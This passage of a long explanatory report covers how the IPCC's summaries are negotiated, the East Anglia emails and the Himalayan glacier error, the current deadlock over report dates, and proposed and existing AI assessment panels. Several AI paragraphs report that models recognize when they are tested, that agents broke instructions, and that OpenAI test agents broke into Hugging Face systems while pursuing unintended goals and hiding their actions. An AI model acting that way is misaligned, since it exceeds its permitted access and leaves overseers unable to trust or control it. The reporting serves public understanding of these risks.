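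The argument over country groups ended differently. The authors wanted to show emissions for the World Bank's four income groups, from low to high. They argued that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that without such groups readers would not see how little the poorest countries contributed. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* noted that the graphs also showed emissions growing fastest in middle-income countries.

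India, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and several other developing countries objected. Third World Resurgence sets out their case. The IPCC authors had assigned each country permanently to one group, which the objectors said could distort the trends. This was a fair objection, because China counted as a poor country for much of the period. The objectors also openly gave a political reason. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission limits only for richer countries, governments were now negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the objectors expected negotiators to use the graphs against them.

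A contact group argued for three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on method, but that did not settle the dispute. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, reported that there was no agreement, and delegates deleted four figures and the accompanying text.

David Victor, one of the authors, complained to Carbon Brief that a few countries can block findings that many scientists consider robust. Edenhofer answered that the summary was still scientifically credible, and the deleted material did remain in the chapters. Several authors also published the figures in the journal *Science*. Both men were right. The summary remained credible because it contained nothing false, but it had lost information that bore directly on the negotiations. In Cash and colleagues' terms, governments had made the summary more legitimate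 but less salient. The episode is also hard to reconcile with the claim by John Houghton, a former co-chair of Working Group I, that governments had never changed a summary for political reasons.

Findings that some governments dislike can stay in the summary if authors prepare for objections. The carbon budget was among the most disputed items when governments approved the Working Group I summary in September 2013, and was reportedly the last part to pass. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the emphasis on cumulative emissions, partly because it put all the attention on CO2. Lahn found in *Changing climate change* that the authors had anticipated this resistance from the review comments and had worked on the chapter's text with it in mind.

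Approval usually makes summaries longer, although deletions like those in Berlin attract the most attention. Mach and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, and all eight had grown. The fourth assessment's summaries grew from an average of 5,572 words to 7,270. Some additions make technical sentences clearer, and De Pryck thinks most government comments help in this way. Others are caveats. For example, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for the word "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions in a summary from the sixth assessment, which would leave room for fossil fuels burned with carbon capture. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53.

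A government can approve a summary without committing to act on it, or even agreeing with it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at that year's COP, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

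## What has damaged the IPCC, and why is it deadlocked now?

The IPCC's worst publicity came in the winter of 2009–10, from stolen emails and a mistake in the body of a chapter. Fights over the wording of summaries rarely make the front page.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen summit, someone posted online more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit compiles one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its scientists wrote for the IPCC. Police later concluded that the thief had hacked in from outside, but never identified anyone.

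In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph he was preparing for the cover of a WMO brochure. He meant a decline in the density of wood in certain northern trees, but many readers thought he meant a decline in global temperature, even though 1998 had been the hottest year then on record. Researchers use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but after about 1960 the temperatures estimated from these trees fell while thermometers showed warming. Jones cut off the later tree-ring data and joined thermometer readings to the curve without marking the join.

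Other emails are harder to excuse. In 2004 Jones told the American climatologist Michael Mann (the "Mike" of the trick) that he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is", but the report cited both. In 2008, after a freedom-of-information request about the unit's work for the IPCC, Jones asked Mann to delete emails about that work.

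Three British inquiries reported in 2010: one by a parliamentary committee, one by a scientific panel under Lord Oxburgh, and the longest by a team under Muir Russell, a former civil servant. None found that the scientists had fabricated or manipulated data. Russell's team did call the 1999 graph misleading, and criticized the unit and the university for consistently failing to be open. Critics fairly complained that Oxburgh's report was five pages long and that the university had helped choose the papers he examined. But Russell's team downloaded public temperature readings, wrote its own program in under two days and got much the same warming curve. A year later Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticized the unit, built a new record from many more weather stations and got nearly the same result.

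### How 2035 got into the report

The IPCC itself made the glacier mistake. The Asia chapter of its 2007 report on climate impacts gave the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". The next sentence projected that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

Graham Cogley and three other glacier researchers traced the error in a 2010 letter to *Science*. The glacier areas seem to come from a Russian scientist's 1996 estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, but he gave the date as 2350. The year 2035 appeared in an Indian magazine in 1999 and, soon after, in a *New Scientist* article based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The conservation group WWF repeated it in 2005, and the IPCC cited WWF.

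During review, one expert pointed the authors to research on large glaciers in the region that did not fit the claim, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors kept the date. Line-by-line approval could not catch the error because the date never appeared in the summary for policymakers.

The IPCC then made things worse. When the Indian government published a paper in November 2009 that questioned alarm about the glaciers, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010, after the wrong date had stood for nearly three years, the IPCC's leaders admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence.

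### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It judged the process successful overall but found the management too weak for the size of the job. The IPCC acted on most of the recommendations between late 2010 and 2012.

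| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Set up an executive committee to act between plenaries, with three independent members | Set up the committee, but without the independent members |
| Appoint an executive director to run the secretariat | Kept its existing post of secretary |
| Limit the chair to one assessment | Adopted the limit for later chairs, while Pachauri stayed on |
| Write a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
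| Make review editors check that authors answer the main criticisms | Strengthened its guidance to editors |
| Use the uncertainty scales consistently, and give probabilities only with enough evidence | Issued new guidance to authors |
| Tighten the rules on sources outside scientific journals | Revised the rules |
| Plan how to communicate, especially in a crisis | Adopted a communications strategy |

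It also wrote a procedure for correcting errors. Governments accepted the changes to how authors work but resisted changes that would have given outsiders or a strong executive some authority over the panel. Decisions about the timetable and the money therefore stayed with the plenary, where every government must agree.

### Did people stop trusting the scientists?

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared surveys of Americans in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013). The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, and the share who trusted scientists on the subject fell from 83% to 74%. Belief in warming recovered to 61% by June 2010 and 70% by autumn 2012.

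It is unclear how much of the fall the emails caused. Unemployment rose sharply in the same months, and other researchers found that this explained much of the drop in concern. Jon Krosnick of Stanford, whose surveys asked about trust differently, found no fall. In his surveys, 68% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2008, and 71% did in 2010. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith (2014) estimated from internet searches that public interest in the affair halved about every six days. The emails probably did lasting harm mainly among people who already distrusted climate science, who came to treat them as proof of fraud.

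### Too cautious, or too alarming?

Critics accuse the IPCC of both faults, and there is evidence for each.

The case that the IPCC is too cautious rests mostly on ice and sea level. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with a best estimate of 2.0 in the IPCC's projections. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range assumed ice would not flow into the sea any faster in future, because the authors thought the research too weak to support a number. Readers who missed this caveat got too low a figure. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists lean towards caution because their profession values restraint and punishes false alarms more than failures to warn. If they are right, much of the IPCC's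 caution comes from the scientists who write its reports and would remain even if governments took no part.

Alarmism is easier to find in the reports on impacts. The 2007 report said that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020, and the InterAcademy Council's committee criticized it for expressing high confidence in this claim on little evidence. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the regional chapters of the same report and found nothing that undermined the main conclusions, but noted that the summary concentrated on harmful effects. A later complaint concerns RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario that many researchers used as a forecast of business as usual, although it required coal use to grow roughly fivefold by 2100. In 2021 the IPCC itself described such high emissions as unlikely. President Trump has also attacked the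 IPCC over the scenario, with claims that Carbon Brief judged false in May 2026.

Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in either direction in old temperature projections, so the charges that the IPCC is too cautious or too alarming get little support on temperature. Each is partly true, but of different chapters. The IPCC has since found a better way to handle ice-sheet loss. Its 2021 report gives a likely range for sea-level rise and separately states that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high.

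### A quarrel about dates

The current deadlock is over when to publish the reports and has little to do with their content. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish its final synthesis in 2029. They have never agreed on when to publish the three working-group volumes. In earlier cycles they settled this within seven to 23 months, based on the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (April 2026). They failed for the sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026, 39 months into the cycle.

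The dates matter because of the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Experts will examine the evidence for the next one from June 2027 to June 2028, and governments will draw their conclusions at COP33 in November 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables under consideration by the end of the week in Addis Ababa.

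| Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Volumes ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |

Even the fastest would deliver only the physical science before the experts finish in June 2028.

European governments, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026) counts nearly 80 climate-vulnerable nations that take this position. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the timing matters to them because IPCC authors sat in the workshops at the first stocktake, in 2023, and could push back when a country's claims departed from the evidence.

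Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Kenya want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to wait until 2029. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) also lists China. Their main argument is about capacity, because a ministry with two or three climate specialists would have to review thousands of pages for several volumes at once. Researchers in poorer countries also take longer to get published in journals, so an early cut-off date for literature excludes more of their work. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, said the faster schedule left them too little time to do research, publish it and have meaningful input. India and Saudi Arabia also object in principle to fitting the science to a political calendar.

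Supporters of the faster schedule deny that it is rushed. Luxembourg's delegates argued that the fair comparison was with the fifth assessment, because the pandemic had slowed the sixth. But that comparison supports the other side more. The fifth took six years from its start to its last working-group volume, the same as the slowest schedule in the table. The schedule ending in September 2028 is ten months shorter.

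The capacity argument is still awkward for Saudi Arabia to make on behalf of poor countries, because the poorest group wants the reports sooner. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both clear obstruction by countries with an interest in late reports and legitimate complaints about inclusion. She seems right on both points. But the countries that favour a slower timetable did not cause every delay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that in Bangkok in March, Saudi Arabia and India insisted on discussing the timetable, and Saudi Arabia warned that postponing it could hold up the budget. Germany, France and a dozen others backed the chairman, Jim Skea, who preferred informal talks. Governments at the Bangkok meeting also failed to approve the minutes of the previous three meetings, because some wanted to record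 which countries had said what.

### Money, and what happened in December

The rival timetables diverge from 2027, so paying for a particular meeting that year means choosing a schedule, which tied the budget to the dispute over dates. The panel was already short of money. By March its spending had exceeded contributions for several years, and the United States, historically its largest donor, had announced in January that it was leaving. The Addis Ababa session overran, and many delegates from the least developed countries and small islands had to leave before Skea suspended it, according to *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that Skea called it a "profound disappointment".

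Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Governments met online in the first week of December and, early on the 4th, agreed on a partial budget. They put off the decision on the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the deal a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. More than 30 had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. This is good evidence that the capacity problem is real, even if it is also useful to others. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the panel's upbeat announcement was "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

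The authors are still writing. More than 250 scientists have signed an open letter promising to continue, though one lead author told AFP that she could not book flights to her group's April meeting because nobody knew whether it would take place. Authors can block a sentence in an approval session, but they have no such power over the calendar or the budget. The lack of a decision has done little harm so far because work could continue under any of the timetables. From 2027, each postponement will make the faster timetables harder to meet, so governments that prefer 2029 can get that date by withholding their agreement.

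### Reporting on something that changes quickly

A late report does less harm in climate science than it would in most subjects, because the central estimate of climate sensitivity has barely moved since 1979. A volume that arrives a year late is still mostly right, whereas AI forecasts can shift substantially within three months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that estimates of the danger from AI will depend on institutions that can keep the underlying models up to date. The IPCC finds this the hardest part of its job. In 2017 it considered shortening its cycle to five years, or lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, but the group that studied the options could not agree on any of them.

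Climate scientists have partly worked around this. Forster and colleagues recalculate the IPCC's main indicators every year, using its methods but without seeking government approval. A body that reports on AI could likewise let scientists control frequent updates and have governments negotiate a less frequent report. It would also need to set publication dates and secure several years' funding at the start, before anyone knows whom a particular report will embarrass. And it would have to correct mistakes much faster than the IPCC corrected the 2035 date, because a mistake about a frontier model, if left for three years, would still be in the report after the model had been replaced.

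## What would an IPCC for AI do, and do we already have one?

Before the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, governments had already adapted the IPCC's design for biodiversity and, in June 2025, for chemicals. An older set of panels on the ozone layer worked without the IPCC's best-known feature, line-by-line approval.

### Biodiversity, chemicals and ozone

Governments founded the biodiversity platform IPBES in 2012. They kept the IPCC's plenary, volunteer authors and government-approved summary, but not its permanent working groups. IPBES forms a new team of authors for each subject and takes about three years to produce a report. Its authors can also draw on government and charity reports, and on what indigenous peoples and local communities know about their land, little of which appears in journals. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) think this flexibility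 made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy (*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

One of its first reports, in 2016, covered bees and other pollinators, and several countries formed a coalition that year to protect them. Its 2019 global assessment estimated that about a million species face extinction. That assessment informed the talks that produced the 2022 Kunming-Montreal framework, in which governments agreed to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. An effect on what governments do outside negotiations is harder to find. Governments fully met none of the twenty biodiversity targets they had set for 2020.

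The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which governments agreed on in Uruguay in June 2025, also has a plenary but is too new to have influenced anything. Its founders added "horizon scanning", a duty to look for dangers that no treaty covers yet, and help for poorer countries in building their own expertise. Conflicts of interest were contentious because the companies that sell a chemical often hold much of the data on its toxicity.

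The ozone panels started work in 1989, before the IPCC had published a report, so they are not a copy of it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires its members to review their controls at least every four years against current science. Separate panels cover the atmosphere, the effects of ultraviolet light, and the technology and cost of replacing the harmful chemicals. Governments don't approve the panels' reports line by line. Many members of the technology panel work for companies that make or use the chemicals, and they have been able to tell diplomats which substitutes would work and how soon.

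Governments acted quickly on these reports. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, CFCs, by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. The policy scholar Edward Parson gives the technology panel much of the credit. But the panel's industry members had a reason to be candid, because the treaty already limited the old products and their employers stood to profit from selling new ones.

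### The proposals for AI

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) is a rival to the commission on frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed the same year. It was published five days before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The seven people behind it included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Suleyman and colleagues took the IPCC as their inspiration but wanted their panel to be as free of politics as possible. It would study only safety and security. It would estimate when AI will reach particular milestones and help create new measures of AI's abilities where none exist, which goes further than the IPCC's reviews of published work.

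They also wanted the panel to protect companies' intellectual property, so that companies would be comfortable sharing detailed information. That might well work, but a panel that relies on companies' goodwill for its evidence would find it awkward to publish conclusions those companies dislike. The seven also didn't say who would pay for the panel.

Pouget and colleagues, writing after a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, doubted that any single body could do the job. A panel that wants worldwide support has to cover what most countries care about, including AI's benefits, but a wider scope slows its work and creates more room for disagreement. Officials are more likely to accept a report they helped draft, though their involvement can weaken it. Requiring peer review protects quality but excludes the newest results, many of which companies never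 submit to a journal.

They therefore proposed two bodies. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, taking several years, with governments helping to write a broad report on risks and benefits. Independent scientists would separately publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, with full control of the text. They considered three possible hosts but were satisfied with none. The network of national AI safety institutes represented too few countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council depended on project-by-project funding. Pouget and colleagues advised the two bodies to cooperate but keep their publication dates independent, so that a delay at the UN wouldn't hold up the scientists. The IPCC's current trouble with its timetable suggests this was good advice.

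Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the largest annual conference of AI researchers should take on this role. He separates producing evidence, summarizing it and forming a consensus about it, and thinks nobody is forming that consensus for AI. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it can reach more of the field than a committee can. He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

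His examples show most clearly what an IPCC for AI might usefully settle. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run tests that reflect "the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tests those are. President Biden's executive order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers think such a compute threshold works well, some think it is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures. Regulators have to pick a threshold despite this disagreement, and scientists could at least tell them how well each possible metric predicts danger and what it costs to measure.

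Bommasani calls the NeurIPS process legitimate if scientists can easily take part. Cash and colleagues used "legitimate" to mean that the users of an assessment think it is fair. NeurIPS is clearly weak by that standard, since a ministry in Nairobi has no more say in a machine-learning conference than it had in the climate meetings at Villach. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can manage this conflict of interest with rules like those for reviewing papers.

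### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by 28 countries and the European Union. His team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two short updates followed that autumn because a yearly report had proved too slow. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition on 3 February 2026, in time for India's summit later that month. Every edition has come out ahead of a summit, which gives the writers a deadline that no government can delay by withholding its agreement.

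The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and how well anyone can test for those risks and reduce them. It leaves out narrower systems such as facial recognition. It only touches on benefits, and Ireland's representative objected to the interim version as "excessively negative". Its writers may cite work that has not passed peer review if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods and limits.

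Governments advise on the International AI Safety Report but do not approve it. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts kept "full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Few poorer countries took part at the start, and Britain wrote the rules alone. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

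### The UN AI Panel

Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to a group of advisers to the Secretary-General who spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international talks on AI. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create the panel, and they did so on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

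Governments disagreed over how much control to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and has since joined the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that his side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more influence over who sat on it. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, whereas in 1987 the United States had insisted on an intergovernmental panel for climate. Everyone at the UN agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Unable to settle much else, governments adopted a vague text that did not say who would write the panel's rules. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary that writes theirs.

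UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that AI governance was not a matter for the UN. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from any government or other source. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are co-chairs.

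The members first met in March and had about four months before governments gathered in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They held more than 60 meetings online and one in person, in Madrid, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report concluded that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and newer models have since scored well above that. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The panel also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that agents had already broken some.

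Much of the text concerns who has AI and who lacks it. A panel made up mostly of American and British safety researchers would probably have given this subject less prominence. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China holds 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but AI works well in only a few of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

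The members also say they don't know whether faster work on single tasks will make a whole economy grow faster, how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or which forms of regulation work. On jobs, they report that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

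In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. He argues that this wording leaves out the people who design the systems, and that policymakers will inherit the omission. Wording does carry over from assessments into policy, as oil producers knew when they objected to "fossil fuels" in IPCC outlines. But the panel's members trace most harm to decisions about design and deployment in a passage Salvaggio himself quotes, and elsewhere they describe how much power private companies hold.

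On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first of its thematic briefs on urgent subjects. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel, the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel first blamed poor basic security, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict that people would lose control of AI, but said this uncertainty was not evidence of safety.

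The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published this brief faster than the IPCC has ever published anything. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one unedited. The accompanying statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" would not have passed the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The full report is due in 2027, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists the next deadline as May, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York.

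### How close are they to the IPCC?

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments elect a scientific bureau, which chooses authors from nominees and others | Britain set up the process under a chair; countries and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members whom the Secretary-General proposes |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts themselves | The members themselves, by broad consensus |
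| How often | Every six or seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| What evidence | Published research, mostly from journals | Published work that the authors judge to be of high quality | Existing research, including preprints and company documents |
| Tie to a treaty | Informs the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement's global stocktake | None; informs AI summits | None; informs the UN's Global Dialogue |

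If an IPCC for AI means a body that reviews the research for governments, two already exist, but governments don't negotiate a common text in either. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a report run by scientists alone, because it could dilute the content on AI's risks and would waste the UN's ability to bring governments in. The General Assembly chose roughly that kind of report, so both of AI's reports are written quickly by experts, and there is still no slower, intergovernmental report.

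### Is there enough science, and can outsiders see it?

AI researchers disagree about far more than climate scientists do. Bommasani notes that some expect machines to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard AI as important but ordinary technology. But he argues that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC existed, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurement and on how to reduce uncertainty. As an example, he says experts differ on how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights, but broadly accept that the question is how much risk publication adds beyond what people can already do.

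This answer works well for tests and thresholds but less well for the worst outcomes. Bommasani acknowledges an old criticism of the IPCC, that authors seeking consensus settle on the middle of the range, where they have numbers, and play down extremes. In AI, experts disagree most about the extremes, and governments most need advice on them. A panel could report the extremes separately, as the IPCC now does with ice-sheet loss. But the IPCC's authors have measurements and physical models, and nobody has an equivalent for AI agents.

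Company secrecy is the harder problem. Anyone with access to a library can check an IPCC chapter against its sources, as Cogley's group did when it traced the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. With AI, the UN's panel members report that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity to detect dishonesty, need access that outsiders lack. The Safety Report has had no way to accept confidential data.

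Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national safety institutes, collect companies' data and remove or combine the sensitive parts before scientists use it. METR's investigation of Anthropic came close to this arrangement. METR could not have estimated the speed-up from published papers alone, but outsiders have to take the unpublished evidence on trust. An assessment that uses such evidence will be better informed than one limited to public sources, but also harder to correct. A panel can only ask developers for test results, so a law requiring them to disclose those results would do more than any panel can.

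### Are the members independent?

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He doubts that the panel can shield them from their employers, some of which have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research. Industry experts were an asset to the ozone panels, but they were mostly advising on substitutes their companies could sell. An AI company's employee gains nothing by advising governments that the company's next model is too dangerous to release.

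Excluding such people would also do damage, because companies train nearly all frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them. Four people out of 40 are too few to control a text that needs broad consensus. Clear rules on who steps aside and when would be more useful than a ban. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, 23 years after it was founded and following an embarrassing error. The UN panel should adopt one sooner.

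The panel's funding raises a similar question. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. A link to an early investor is weaker than a salary from the company, but it matters more for a panel that depends on donations. Regular contributions from many governments would help, although the IPCC's finances show that these can stop too.

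### Does a report matter if governments haven't approved it?

The IPCC holds week-long sessions in large part because a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to dispute it later. Pouget and colleagues also value the process itself, because officials who spend years on a report learn the subject and get to know each other. Officials had no comparable part in writing the UN's report on AI.

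Reports can carry weight without government approval, however. Since 1955 a UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation has reported to the General Assembly. Governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve them, and the assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the results. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids questions of economic benefit and safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it.

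The IPCC's own meetings provide the best argument against government approval. Saudi Arabia's economy depends on oil, and its delegates have spent decades weakening sentences about fossil fuels. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, so under a consensus rule the two governments with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding could each block it. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, and an approval role might not have kept it involved, since it is leaving the IPCC after approving its summaries for more than thirty years. Because AI changes so fast, it was probably right not to require government approval for the annual report. Governments could still negotiate a short statement every few years on the findings that have held up, which would recover some of the political benefit without delaying the science.

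James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that an IPCC for AI would be a historic mistake, because an official body would politicize an unsettled science and encourage governments to regulate too soon. The IPCC's record only partly supports him. Its reports have exaggerated some dangers, such as African crop losses, and understated others, such as rising seas. Governments also regulate without waiting for a panel. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before either AI body had published a full report. Without such a body, officials would rely more on what companies and campaigners tell them.

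His worry about an official view is better founded. The UN panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, but when the preliminary report came out, Ressa said in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. That is a judgement about what people should accept, and it goes further than the report's balanced summary. The UN panel also overlaps with the Safety Report. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. Four other panel members contributed to the first Safety Report, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel's report cites the second Safety Report for several of its central claims, including that safety now depends largely on developers' goodwill. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN against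 relying too much on a single outside report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

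## Why did the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets achieve less than hoped?

Like the IPCC, the scientific panels on AI can inform governments but cannot oblige them to do anything. Governments needed a treaty to take on obligations over climate change, and they decided to write it in stages.

### Principles first, obligations later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets an aim, some principles and a schedule of meetings, and leaves detailed obligations to later treaties called protocols. Governments can join before they know what they will have to do. This method had just worked for the ozone layer. A convention signed in Vienna in 1985 required almost nothing, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that damage ozone. Held and Roger's *Three Models of Global Climate Governance* describes how governments deliberately copied this approach for climate.

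Governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992 after only two years of talks. It aims to stabilize greenhouse gases in the air at a level that avoids dangerous human interference with the climate, but doesn't specify that level. Under its best-known principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, all countries must act, but richer and higher-emitting ones must act first and do the most. Annex I lists the countries expected to lead, 24 industrialized countries and 11 former communist ones. They were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this target was not binding.

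A country joins the Annex I list only if it agrees to, however rich it becomes. Singapore was already richer per person than Portugal in 1992, but only Portugal was on the list. In Berlin in 1995, governments decided that the next treaty would set binding limits for Annex I countries and add no new commitments for anyone else. At Kyoto, developing countries also refused a proposal that they make voluntary commitments. They had a strong case for refusing. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, put emissions in 1995 at 19.3 tonnes of CO2 per person in the United States and 0.85 in India.

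### How the targets worked

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 aimed to cut the listed countries' combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Each country had its own limit, set out in an annex to the treaty (Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) reproduces the text). The limit determined how many permits a country received for the five years, with one permit for each tonne of CO2e:

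permits = 5 × emissions in 1990 × limit as a percentage of 1990

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 92% therefore received 460 million permits.

| Country | Limit, as % of 1990 emissions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | 92 | Met its limit |
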